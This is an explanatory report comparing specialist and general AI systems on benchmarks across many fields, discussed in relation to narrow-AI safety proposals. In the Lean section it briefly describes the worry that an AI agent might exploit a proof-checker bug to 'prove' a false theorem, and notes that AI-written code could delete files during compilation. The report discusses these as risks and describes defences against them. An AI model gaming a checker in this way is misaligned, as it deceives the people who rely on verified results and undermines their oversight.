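Medical training can also make a model worse. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Meta's general model Llama-3.1-8B with UltraMedical, a version trained further on medical text. Both models had to choose the right definition of a term from a patient's notes, and to decide whether a word was jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand. The general model scored 76.1% on definitions and UltraMedical scored 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On spotting jargon, the general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%. Guessing would score 50%.

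On the jargon task, UltraMedical got 368 items wrong that the general model got right, and in 367 of them it had labelled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon. It was also too confident. Keng and Sun traced the problem to a few parts of the network that push towards the answer "jargon". These parts were already present in the general model, but the medical training had strengthened their influence. Reducing that influence recovered three points.

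Keng and Sun compared only one pair of models, and they couldn't separate the effect of medical training in general from the effect of how UltraMedical's makers did it. Their result is more a warning about careless adaptation than a case against adapting models. The same caution applies to comparisons that favour general models. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but the models also differed in age, scale and overall ability, so the paper cautions against concluding that medical training is useless.

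### Radiology

Specialists have a better chance of staying ahead with medical images. Developers can train a general model on a great deal of medical text from the public internet, but hospitals keep most of their scans private. Many AI tools that radiologists use also do a single job, such as finding bleeding on a brain scan, and their developers can collect thousands of labelled examples for that job.

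*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* found that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical image tasks. MedGemma was also far cheaper, and the most expensive rival had 500 times the computing cost of the smallest MedGemma. Better general models are now available, so the lead may have shrunk.

MedGemma is not narrow, though. It did only slightly worse than Gemma 3 on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The evaluation presents this as an advantage, because a medical assistant has to follow instructions and talk to many kinds of user, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to restrict a model to one domain.

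### Microsoft's diagnostic system runs on general models

Suleyman's talk of medical superintelligence is based on Microsoft's research on MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before it makes a diagnosis. King and Nori (2025) report in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it solved up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced doctors.

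MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, meaning software that organises the work of other models. Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’* lists OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini among those it used. It has a general model play a panel of doctors, who suggest diagnoses, challenge one another and monitor the cost of tests. In Microsoft's technical paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 solved 78.6% of the cases by itself and about 80% inside MAI-DxO, which also cut the cost of testing by around 70%. Only a more expensive set-up reached 85%. Most of the diagnostic skill was therefore already in the general model, and Microsoft's main contribution was to reduce the cost of testing.

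The doctors in the comparison worked without reference books or colleagues. According to Becker's Hospital Review, they got 20% of the cases right, and MAI-DxO got 80%. This is an impressive result for AI in medicine, but it compares AI with people, so it doesn't show that a specialist system beats a general one.

### Law

Harvey, an American company that sells AI to law firms, went from building a custom model to offering general ones in about a year. In 2024 it worked with OpenAI on a model with extra training on American case law. That August it published BigLaw Bench, a test based on work lawyers bill to clients, such as drafting documents and analysing contracts. A system's score is roughly the share of a lawyer-quality piece of work it completes, with deductions for errors. Harvey's own system came first, ahead of the leading general models.

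In May 2025 Harvey reported that seven other models, three of them from companies other than OpenAI, had overtaken the system it had originally tested. Harvey announced that it would add models from Anthropic and Google to its product. It now had more reason to choose well among other companies' models than to train its own.

Harvey produced both results itself. The second looks more trustworthy because it counts against Harvey's earlier work, but Harvey was about to sell access to the models it was praising. In the second, Harvey also compared new general models with a legal system from the previous year. A new custom model built on one of the seven might have retaken the lead until the next general model came out.

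### Finance

BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg described in March 2023, was the most ambitious attempt at a specialist language model. It had 50 billion weights. Bloomberg trained it from scratch on about 363 billion tokens (fragments of words) of financial text, from its own archives and elsewhere, and 345 billion tokens of general text, so even this model's training data was only about half financial. It beat general models of similar size on financial tasks and did about as well on others.

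GPT-4 came out in the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) compared its results with Bloomberg's published results. GPT-4 was better than BloombergGPT at judging whether financial news was good or bad for a company. On a series of questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got more than two-thirds right, while BloombergGPT got about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements.

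The pattern makes sense because working out a growth rate from a table takes arithmetic and careful reading, which a model can learn from almost any subject, while labelling names in a loan agreement depends more on the conventions of the documents. But GPT-4 was probably also trained with many times as much computing power as BloombergGPT, though OpenAI has never published the figure. Nobody trained a GPT-4-sized model on Bloomberg's archive, so we can't tell from the comparison whether financial training was a poor use of computing power or Bloomberg had too little computing power.

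BloombergGPT is now mainly of historical interest. General models have gone through several generations since GPT-4, and they probably lead a model like BloombergGPT at reading and calculation by more than GPT-4 did. A financial company's advantage is more likely to be its data, which it can connect to another company's model. Anthropic took this approach in 2025, when it began selling a version of Claude for financial firms that links a general model to commercial databases of prices, company accounts and deals.

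## Do specialist systems still lead in mathematics and programming?

Mathematics and programming should suit specialist systems better than medicine does. A computer can check the work, so developers can generate almost unlimited practice problems, and training on other subjects helps least when practice is that plentiful.

Specialist systems led in both mathematics and programming for a while. In programming it is easy to see how they lost that lead, because OpenAI built both the specialist and the general model that overtook it.

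### OpenAI's contest specialist and its successor

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's systems. The first, o1, is a general model trained to reason at length. The second, o1-ioi, is a specialist built from o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils. OpenAI trained it further on hard programming problems and added a hand-built procedure for choosing answers. The third, o3, is o1's general successor and has no such procedure.

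IOI contestants get ten hours for six problems worth 100 points each, and may submit up to 50 programs per problem. Each problem has subtasks, which are easier versions worth part of the points. A model can write thousands of programs in that time, so the difficulty is deciding which 50 to submit. For o1-ioi, OpenAI's software did it like this:

1. It split each problem into subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each one.
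2. It had the model write generators of random test inputs, along with validators that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's rules. It kept inputs that at least 75% of the validators accepted, and used 256 per subtask.
3. It ran every program on these inputs and grouped together the programs whose outputs all matched.
4. It ranked the groups by the average score of their programs. The scores came from a trained scoring function and from errors on the generated and public tests. A group lost points each time the software submitted one of its programs.
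5. It submitted the best program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest down, and stopped working on a subtask once it was solved.

OpenAI set the size of the penalties by simulating this process on earlier olympiads. It also tested all three systems on simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
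|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 98 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8 |

Specialising raised the score: the extra training added 134 points and the selection procedure another 407, although 285 of those came from discarding programs that failed the public tests. But o3 then scored 510 points higher still without the procedure. During training, it had learned its own way to check solutions. For some problems, it wrote a slow program that tried every possibility, then compared the results with those of its fast program.

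At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the field. Choosing its submissions at random would have earned about 156. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems with the same limit of 50 submissions per problem, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI used a crude selection method for o3. It generated about a thousand programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to produce. o1-ioi reached 362.14 only when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem.

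However, o3 also had more training than o1-ioi, and the version tested on the olympiad problems was trained on newer data. OpenAI didn't report a fair test of specialising, which would have given o3 the same contest training and selection procedure as o1-ioi. Still, o1-ioi's lead was as brief as that of Harvey's legal system.

### Small specialists with general teachers

Newer evidence from the chip company NVIDIA is more favorable to specialists. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) started with two of the company's general models, Nemotron 3 Nano (30 billion weights) and Nemotron 3 Ultra (550 billion). They collected 22,000 contest problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model from China, write worked solutions. They trained Nano on 1.2 million of these solutions and Ultra on about 478,000. They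 then trained Nano further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only when its program passed every test.

The table gives results for a single attempt. IOI results are the percentage of points earned, and the other two are the percentage of problems solved. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of hard contest problems.

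| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, untuned | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano, tuned | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Ultra, untuned | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra, tuned | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

The tuned Nano outscored the untuned Ultra, a model 18 times its size, on the olympiad problems and came close on the other two tests. These results give a company that has to run a model millions of times a day a strong reason to specialise. But GLM-5.2, another general Chinese model, beat both tuned models on every test without any tuning by NVIDIA.

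Nearly all of Nano's improvement came from training on the worked solutions, which raised its olympiad score from 21.7% to 46.7%. Reinforcement learning added less than two points, and without the worked solutions it raised the score to only 24.9%. Training on a general model's solutions is distillation, and the specialist's quality depended heavily on which model was the teacher. When GLM-5.2 replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash as Ultra's teacher, the tuned Ultra's score rose from 50.7% to 59.4%, a bigger gain than the original tuning had produced. The new score was still below GLM-5.2's own 66%.

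The team ran this better-trained Ultra on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest in August, under the contestants' rules on time, submissions and internet access. The system wrote 200 programs per problem, submitted ten, and used the scores to guide the next 200, for five rounds. In the last round it wrote 1,000 and chose among them by running them on generated tests, much as o1-ioi had. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

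The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and it used up to 760 NVIDIA processors, so it didn't compete on equal resources. It is also hard to tell how much the specialising mattered. Later runs with the standard five rounds and no special final selection averaged 521.7, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so the contest-specific adjustments made little measurable difference. Ficek and colleagues don't report running the untuned GLM-5.2 with the same search, and it might have done as well.

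For the live run, the team stored Ultra's weights less precisely, which lowered its single-attempt score by 6.6 points but let it write programs 3.7 times as fast. Under the time limit, the extra attempts more than made up for the lost accuracy. Commercial specialists, such as the code editor Cursor's coding models, can also compete on speed and price. But all of NVIDIA's models began with general pretraining, and AI research itself depends on programming, so these specialists are not narrow in the way the safety proposals need.

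### From formal provers to general models at the olympiad

Mathematics has had more narrowly specialized systems. Some write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to *LAMP* (2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined reinforcement learning with Lean, which checked whether each attempt had succeeded. AlphaGeometry 2, which was used alongside AlphaProof, came from a line of systems in which a language model guides a program that applies rules of geometry.

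Both systems attempted the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where contestants write six proofs worth seven points each. Together they scored one point below the gold-medal cutoff (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*), at a time when no general model was close.

A year later, general models had caught up. Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems in ordinary mathematical prose, for 35 points out of 42. A formal prover, Aristotle, also solved five, and a computer had checked its proofs. The American company Harmonic, which built it, describes three parts in *Aristotle* (2025):

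- A search program builds the proof one step at a time. A language model suggests the next step, and Lean returns whatever remains to be proved. If a step leaves several things to prove, the search tries the hardest one first, because the step is useless if any of them fails.
- A planning system writes an ordinary proof, breaks it into small intermediate results, translates those into Lean and passes them to the search. If some of them fail, it revises the list and tries again.
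- A geometry program, Yuclid, works out consequences from fixed rules and equations. It needs no neural network for this and can solve 17 of a set of 30 geometry problems in about 0.4 seconds.

Yuclid is extremely narrow, but the rest of Aristotle isn't. Aristotle's search started from a pretrained language model, and Harmonic wanted the system to reason in words because people have written far more mathematics in ordinary language than in Lean. Early in training, the company forced the model to write comments between the lines of its proofs. Later the company could stop forcing this, because the model kept writing comments when it was rewarded only for successful proofs.

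One of the strongest formal provers was first trained on human writing, which counts against STEM AI, Hubinger's proposal to train a model only on abstract problems. Formal mathematics is about the best subject for such a model, since it doesn't involve people and Lean can check any number of attempts. A prover that learned only from Lean might still eventually become just as good.

By 2026 the olympiad had become too easy to separate the best systems. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports a perfect result for a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) describes an informal test in which Deedy Das, an American investor, gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the mathematics start-up Axiom Math. He reported that all four scored the maximum 42 points,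 so the specialist tied with the general models.

NVIDIA's entry scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, and the team published how it worked. It used three versions of Ultra, one general and two tuned for proofs, without Lean or any other tool. In Moshkov and colleagues' experiments, adding a second version solved problems the first couldn't, while doubling the first version's attempts helped little. The specialists were useful here as additions to a general model.

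The versions also marked one another's proofs, and at the end of the contest their marks implied a total of about 32 points. This was higher than the official score because they overmarked two problems, each of which received only one point from the official graders. A separate panel of AI models later marked the proofs and made the same mistake. AI judges can miss the same errors as the system they are judging, so a proof they all accept may still be wrong.

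### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Lean is more useful for longer proofs, and the longest so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, but it has an equivalent form about prime numbers. Suppose each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, independently of the others. The hypothesis implies that the true number of primes up to *n* differs from the number predicted this way by not much more than √*n*.

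On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's general model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that Alpöge published only 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written by hand.

Nobody could read all 17 million lines, but other mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined carefully. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files and got the same result. Two separate tools then confirmed that his theorem exactly matched the one in Mathlib, and several independent checkers accepted the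 proof.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. It passed six checkers the next day, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it, and Michael Rubinstein, who ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo, is writing a guide for human readers. Its second draft runs to 265 pages and still takes thirteen steps of the argument as assumptions.

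The most famous result in mathematics came from Claude, which is not a narrow system because it also writes software and answers questions about cooking. Williams suggests that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. That may be true, but it would make Claude uneven rather than narrow, and a safety policy can't rely on weaknesses that the next version may not have.

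### A narrow checker for general models

In this work, a general model finds the argument and a much simpler program checks it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking, but it can't suggest proofs or distinguish important theorems from trivial ones.

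Being so limited makes the kernel easier to trust, because people can write independent versions of a small program and compare them. Such checks became urgent in 2026, when AI models got good at finding bugs in the kernel. Some bugs would let somebody "prove" that 0 = 1. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the worry that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit such a bug than to write the requested proof. Breitner had seen no agent try this unless told to. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner's own, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

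AI proofs checked in Lean have held up well so far. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that mathematicians had withdrawn several AI results without Lean certificates but none that had one. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Lean also played a major part in both rival AI projects on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

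However, the kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the theorem people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's whole numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Somebody has to read the statement to catch such errors. That was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib. It is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom Math announced in October, because the meaning of that statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem.

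### Who should write the Lean?

Writing proofs in Lean might require broader abilities than checking them, which is a narrow job. Specialised provers used to dominate the standard tests, but *Construction-Verification* (2026) found that general models consistently did better in applied mathematics, where a system has to construct the right mathematical object before it can prove anything about it. The paper's explanation is that specialised training had damaged the provers' ability to follow instructions.

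*Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) connects Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, to Lean and a few search tools instead of using a trained prover, so switching to a better model is enough to improve it. *LEAP* (2026) also got competitive results from general models. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading general model check their own papers.

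The best argument for a specialist comes from *AIProver* (2026), which tested systems on turning research mathematics into Lean. Working alone, its small Lean specialist completed 36.7% of the tasks, Claude Code completed 41.9%, and Aristotle, the previous year's gold-medal prover, completed 18.4%. When Claude Code did the planning and left the Lean to the specialist, they completed 79.8%. Most of that gain doesn't require a specialist, since Claude Code reached 72.5% with the tools from *Numina-Lean-Agent*. The specialist added about seven points and cut the cost by 24%.

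This is close to Drexler's network of services, except that a general model does the planning. The arrangement improves safety by making a result trustworthy even if the model that produced it isn't, but it doesn't limit what the model can do elsewhere. AI-written Lean code could even, in principle, delete a user's files while compiling. Xena recommends a sandbox for this reason, and the final checks of the Riemann proof used an exported copy that couldn't run any code.

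A narrow checker also needs a domain where people can define success exactly. Mathematics is such a domain, but programming is only partly one, because tests cover only some of the inputs a program will receive. Medical diagnosis is not one, because no hospital could state in Lean what makes a diagnosis good. Aguirre hoped that proof-writing AI would let people guarantee the behaviour of long programs, and after the Riemann proof, length no longer looks like the main obstacle. But somebody still has to write the theorem to be proved, and the objection from Tegmark's reader that nobody can list every indirect harm to rule out still applies.

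## Where do systems trained only on their own domain stay ahead?

Google develops Gemini, one of the leading general models, but in September 2026 it also released WeatherNext 3, which only forecasts the weather. This specialist now supplies forecasts inside the Gemini app, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). Google has just replaced one weather specialist with a larger one, whereas OpenAI replaced its contest programmer, o1-ioi, with its next general model.

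WeatherNext 3, chess engines and most protein models are trained only on their own domain, unlike OpenEvidence and o1-ioi. The lead these domain-trained systems have over general models is therefore the best evidence that narrow AI can stay competitive.

### Chess and Go

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated several models' ratings on the scale of the chess website Lichess, based on 32 games each against chess engines of different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. The paper's own model, Queen, reached 2697 with only about 4 billion weights. The median grandmaster on the site is rated 2730. At its estimated rating, Queen should take about 95% of the points against Gemini.

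The general models play respectable chess. On ordinary positions from human games, Gemini avoided a serious mistake 89% of the time and Queen 97%. This difference adds up over a game. If serious mistakes were independent, Gemini would get through 40 moves without one in about 1% of games, and Queen in about 31%.

Queen joins a small general language model to a 240-million-weight network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, so it is not itself narrow. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed the chess network from an early version, its rating fell from 1782 to 514, the same as a model that had lost all its games. Nearly all the chess skill therefore came from the specialist network.

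Full chess engines, which also search through possible continuations, are stronger still. Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE* mentions that Stockfish's rating has passed 3700, though on a different scale from Lichess's. When Google launched a series of game contests for AI models, its *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* acknowledged that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every leading general model "without a doubt".

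But general models are improving quickly. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one of the general models tested, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average chess.com user. GPT-5.6 Sol plays far better than that, and Bhaskar and colleagues didn't test the GPT-6 models that followed it. For Go, there seem to be no published ratings that put current language models and Go programs on one scale.

### Proteins and genomes

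The gap is much wider in protein structure prediction, the task for which Google DeepMind built AlphaFold. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave four general models the amino-acid sequences of 180 proteins and asked them to write out the position of one carbon atom for each amino acid, without using tools. They scored each predicted shape against the real one, with 1 for a perfect match. Each of the three columns covers a separate set of 60 proteins.

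| System | FoldBench | CASP16 | Recent structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 4 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Random chain | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

ESMFold is a specialist from 2023. The general models produced a readable protein file in 707 of 720 cases, but the folds they predicted were barely better than a chain that wanders at random. The last column makes the specialists look better than they are, because copying the most similar known structure scores 0.844 on the larger set from which those proteins came. On the larger CASP16 set, copying scores only 0.469.

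Liu and colleagues didn't test AlphaFold 3. They did test OpenDDE, a 2026 system that, like AlphaFold 3, can model proteins together with DNA and small molecules. It scored between 0.87 and 0.96 on the full test sets when it had the sequences of related proteins to compare, and between 0.37 and 0.44 without them. Such comparisons help because two amino acids that touch tend to change together over the course of evolution. (OpenDDE could look up sequences published after the test structures, which may have helped it.)

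The same paper offers a rare measurement of how much general training helps with protein folding. The team connected Qwen3.5, a general model with 9 billion weights, to a specialist module that turns a description of a protein into a three-dimensional structure. The small version of the module scored 0.347 when Qwen, not trained on proteins, supplied the description, and 0.346 when given only the letters of the protein's sequence. What Qwen had learned from text therefore raised the score by only 0.001.

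Training Qwen on proteins and attaching a larger module raised the score to 0.808, but a version that bypassed Qwen and took its description from a specialist protein model scored 0.822. The protein training also weakened Qwen's general ability, lowering its score on a set of exam questions from 77.4% to 70.3%.

Transfer may work better in the other direction, from protein data to general reasoning. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), much of the same team trained Qwen3.5 on questions about the shapes of 1,000 proteins, such as whether two parts of the chain touch. Its average on ten tests of spatial, scientific and general reasoning, none of which required predicting a protein's structure, rose from 45.1% to 48.3%. Training on the shapes of random clouds of points added only 0.9 points, and training on shuffled answers lowered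 the average by 0.3. The Calpha project retrained all of Qwen, while this training adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may be why this model gained general ability when Calpha's lost it. If the gain holds up, developers of general models have a reason to train on the specialists' data even if they have no interest in proteins.

Genomics is harder to judge because nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between a general chat model and AlphaGenome, another Google DeepMind system, which predicts how a stretch of DNA affects gene activity. The nearest evidence is Shanghai AI Laboratory's comparison on biological tasks. It didn't include AlphaGenome, but it suggests that a general model's weakness in biology can come simply from a lack of training data.

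### How WeatherNext 3 makes a forecast

Traditional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into cells and use the equations of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. WeatherNext 3 has no such equations and learns from records of past weather. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how it produces a forecast:

1. It takes in two snapshots of the whole atmosphere, six hours apart. Each gives temperature, humidity, wind and other quantities at 13 heights, on a grid with points about 25 kilometres apart, plus surface conditions on a finer grid. It also takes in the last 12 hourly satellite images, the newest of which is about an hour old.
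2. It converts all this into an internal mesh that covers the globe. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, passes information between the points of the mesh.
3. It outputs the weather for the next six hours, with hourly figures for rain, surface temperature and most other things people care about.
4. It feeds much of that output back in and predicts the following six hours. Sixty rounds make a 15-day forecast.
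5. It does this 64 times with different random noise, which gives 64 possible futures. If 16 of them have rain in Leeds on Thursday, the chance of rain is 25%.

A separate part of the network gives the temperature and humidity at any spot on Earth, taking account of its exact elevation. Google trained it on readings from thousands of airports, ships and other stations.

Training has to reward forecasts that are close to the truth and honest about their uncertainty. Google uses a standard measure called the continuous ranked probability score:

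$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X - X'|$$

Here *y* is the observed value, and *X* and *X′* are two values drawn independently from the forecast. The first term is the average error, and the second lowers the score when the forecast is more spread out. Lower scores are better. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20°C. A forecast that was certain of 22°C scores 2. A forecast that gave equal chances to 18°C and 22°C scores 1, even though both of its values were also two degrees off.

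The network gets this feedback for every place, height and time. A 25-kilometre grid has about a million points, so six quantities at 13 heights come to some 80 million numbers for a single moment, and the records go back to 1959. These detailed records are the main reason to expect little help from text. A textbook explains that air cools as it rises over mountains, but a forecaster needs to know how much it cools over particular mountains in a particular wind, and the records contain thousands of examples of that. Text might still help a little, since *Zephyrus* (Varambally, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) points out that weather models can't use written bulletins or field reports.

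Rasp and colleagues compared Google's WeatherNext 3 with AIFS ENS, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), over six weeks in July and August 2026. WeatherNext 3's error for conditions above the surface was about 10% lower on average in the first week of the forecast. On data from 2024, its error for temperature near the ground was up to 40% lower at short range than that of ECMWF's leading physics-based system, measured at weather stations that the network hadn't seen in training. Google was testing its own product, but thermometer readings are a better standard than the AI graders' scores in the medical studies.

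WeatherNext 3 still depends on physics, because ECMWF produces the snapshots it starts from by combining observations with a physics-based model.

No one has published a score for a chat model that writes out a global weather forecast. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that no agent built on a language model matches specialist models in numerical forecasting, including Google DeepMind's earlier model GenCast and Microsoft's Aurora. The specialists also keep improving. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day cyclone forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that used to take meteorologists about a decade.

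### Tables and time series

Banks, hospitals and factories keep much of their data in tables, and want to predict one column, such as whether a borrower will default, from the others. For decades the standard method was to combine many small decision trees. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that over the past year, neural networks trained specifically for tables have overtaken this method on small and medium-sized datasets.

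TabPFN, the best known of these networks, learned mainly from artificial tables. The user supplies a table with some of the answers filled in, and TabPFN predicts the rest in one pass, with no further training. In *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), it beat a wide range of other methods on a benchmark of 51 datasets. The comparison didn't include chat models, so it is unclear how far ahead of them TabPFN is today. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, found that language models come close to the specialists on tables mainly when there are very few examples to learn from. Some of the language models' better results may also be due to test data appearing in their pretraining data.

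TabPFN is a difficult case for restricting AI by field of work, because the same network can predict loan defaults, machine failures and the course of a disease. It accepts only tabular data, but those data can describe a very broad range of subjects.

Several groups have built systems around pretrained language models to forecast time series, which are sequences of measurements such as hourly electricity demand. Rezaee describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues removed or replaced the language model in three of these systems and ran the simplified versions on 13 datasets. The simplified versions did better in most comparisons and took up to a thousand times less time to train and run. Replacing the language model's pretrained weights with random ones didn't make the forecasts worse either. Shuffling the order of the measurements hardly changed the original systems' forecasts, so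 those systems were making little use of the order.

This is stronger evidence than a head-to-head comparison because it isolates the contribution of text, although it covers only three systems. Text can still help when the cause of a change is in the news or the calendar. For example, the survey of forecasting agents mentions EventCast, which uses a language model's summaries of holidays and promotions to help predict online sales.

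### Why these specialists are ahead

A language model's design can handle much of the data that specialist systems use, provided it is trained on that data. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained a Llama model, a standard language-model design, on chess data and got a rating of about 2630, above roughly 90% of grandmasters. ESMFold applies language-model methods to protein sequences, which are also strings of letters. A common explanation for why specialists stay ahead is that their data are not language. This fits weather and electricity demand, but it can't be the reason in chess, since people have written down games as text for centuries.

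Rezaee improves on this explanation by proposing that language models do well when data can be written as a sequence without losing its important structure. A chess position can, because the list of pieces and squares contains everything. The structure of a network of points and links is harder to preserve. In one experiment that Rezaee cites, describing the same network in different words changed a model's accuracy by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task. A map of the atmosphere would presumably lose even more of its structure.

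Another explanation is that these domains supply a lot of feedback. A chess program can play itself indefinitely, and each past day of weather gives hundreds of millions of numbers to check forecasts against. Protein models have far fewer examples to learn from (Calpha's folding module learned to read Qwen from about 85,000 structures), but each structure gives thousands of facts about which parts lie close together.

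Specialists can manage without text when feedback is plentiful, because training on other subjects helps less as a field's own data grow. But plentiful feedback doesn't explain why general models are behind, since programming and mathematics also offer endless practice that a computer can mark, and general models took the lead in both. Developers could train general models on chess or protein structures in the same way, but they have probably put less effort into it because far more customers want a chatbot that writes software than one that plays chess at grandmaster level.

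Specialists' advantages in speed and computing needs are harder for general models to overcome. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* notes that engines like Stockfish evaluate millions of positions per second. *U-Cast* (2026) reports that the design behind WeatherNext 2 produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on a single chip. It also reports that training GenCast took 160 chip-days, a tiny amount by the standards of general models. A chat model writing a hundred numbers a second would need more than nine days to write out the state of the atmosphere at one moment.

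But this rules out only a general model that writes its forecast as text. In Calpha, Qwen produces a special marker instead of writing coordinates, and the folding module then generates the structure directly. A developer could attach a weather module to a general model in the same way, and the forecast would take little longer than it does now. The specialist would still be cheaper for a customer who needs only forecasts.

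Specialists therefore seem most likely to stay ahead in weather forecasting, because the data are hard to write as text, the records are enormous and forecasts have to be ready quickly. Their lead in chess looks less secure below the level of the top engines. A company that cared enough could probably train a general model to play like a grandmaster, but the model couldn't match Stockfish's speed.

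### Tiny networks and robots

A very small network did well on puzzles where none of these advantages seemed to apply. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presented the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights. It scored 45% on the first version of the ARC puzzles and 8% on the second, more than most large language models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each of those models is more than 10,000 times as large.

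*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which lists the work as the winner of its paper award, explains the method. The network starts with the puzzle, a draft answer and a kind of scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad several times, uses it to revise the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times. The similar network it improved on had learned from only about 1,000 examples, so large amounts of data don't explain its success.

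The result shows that a clever design can make up for a lack of breadth and data, at least on small puzzles. But it did not give narrow systems a lasting lead. General models have since mastered the games in the test's third version, at least with a special set-up, whereas the Tiny Recursive Model was designed for puzzles with a fixed question and a single answer.

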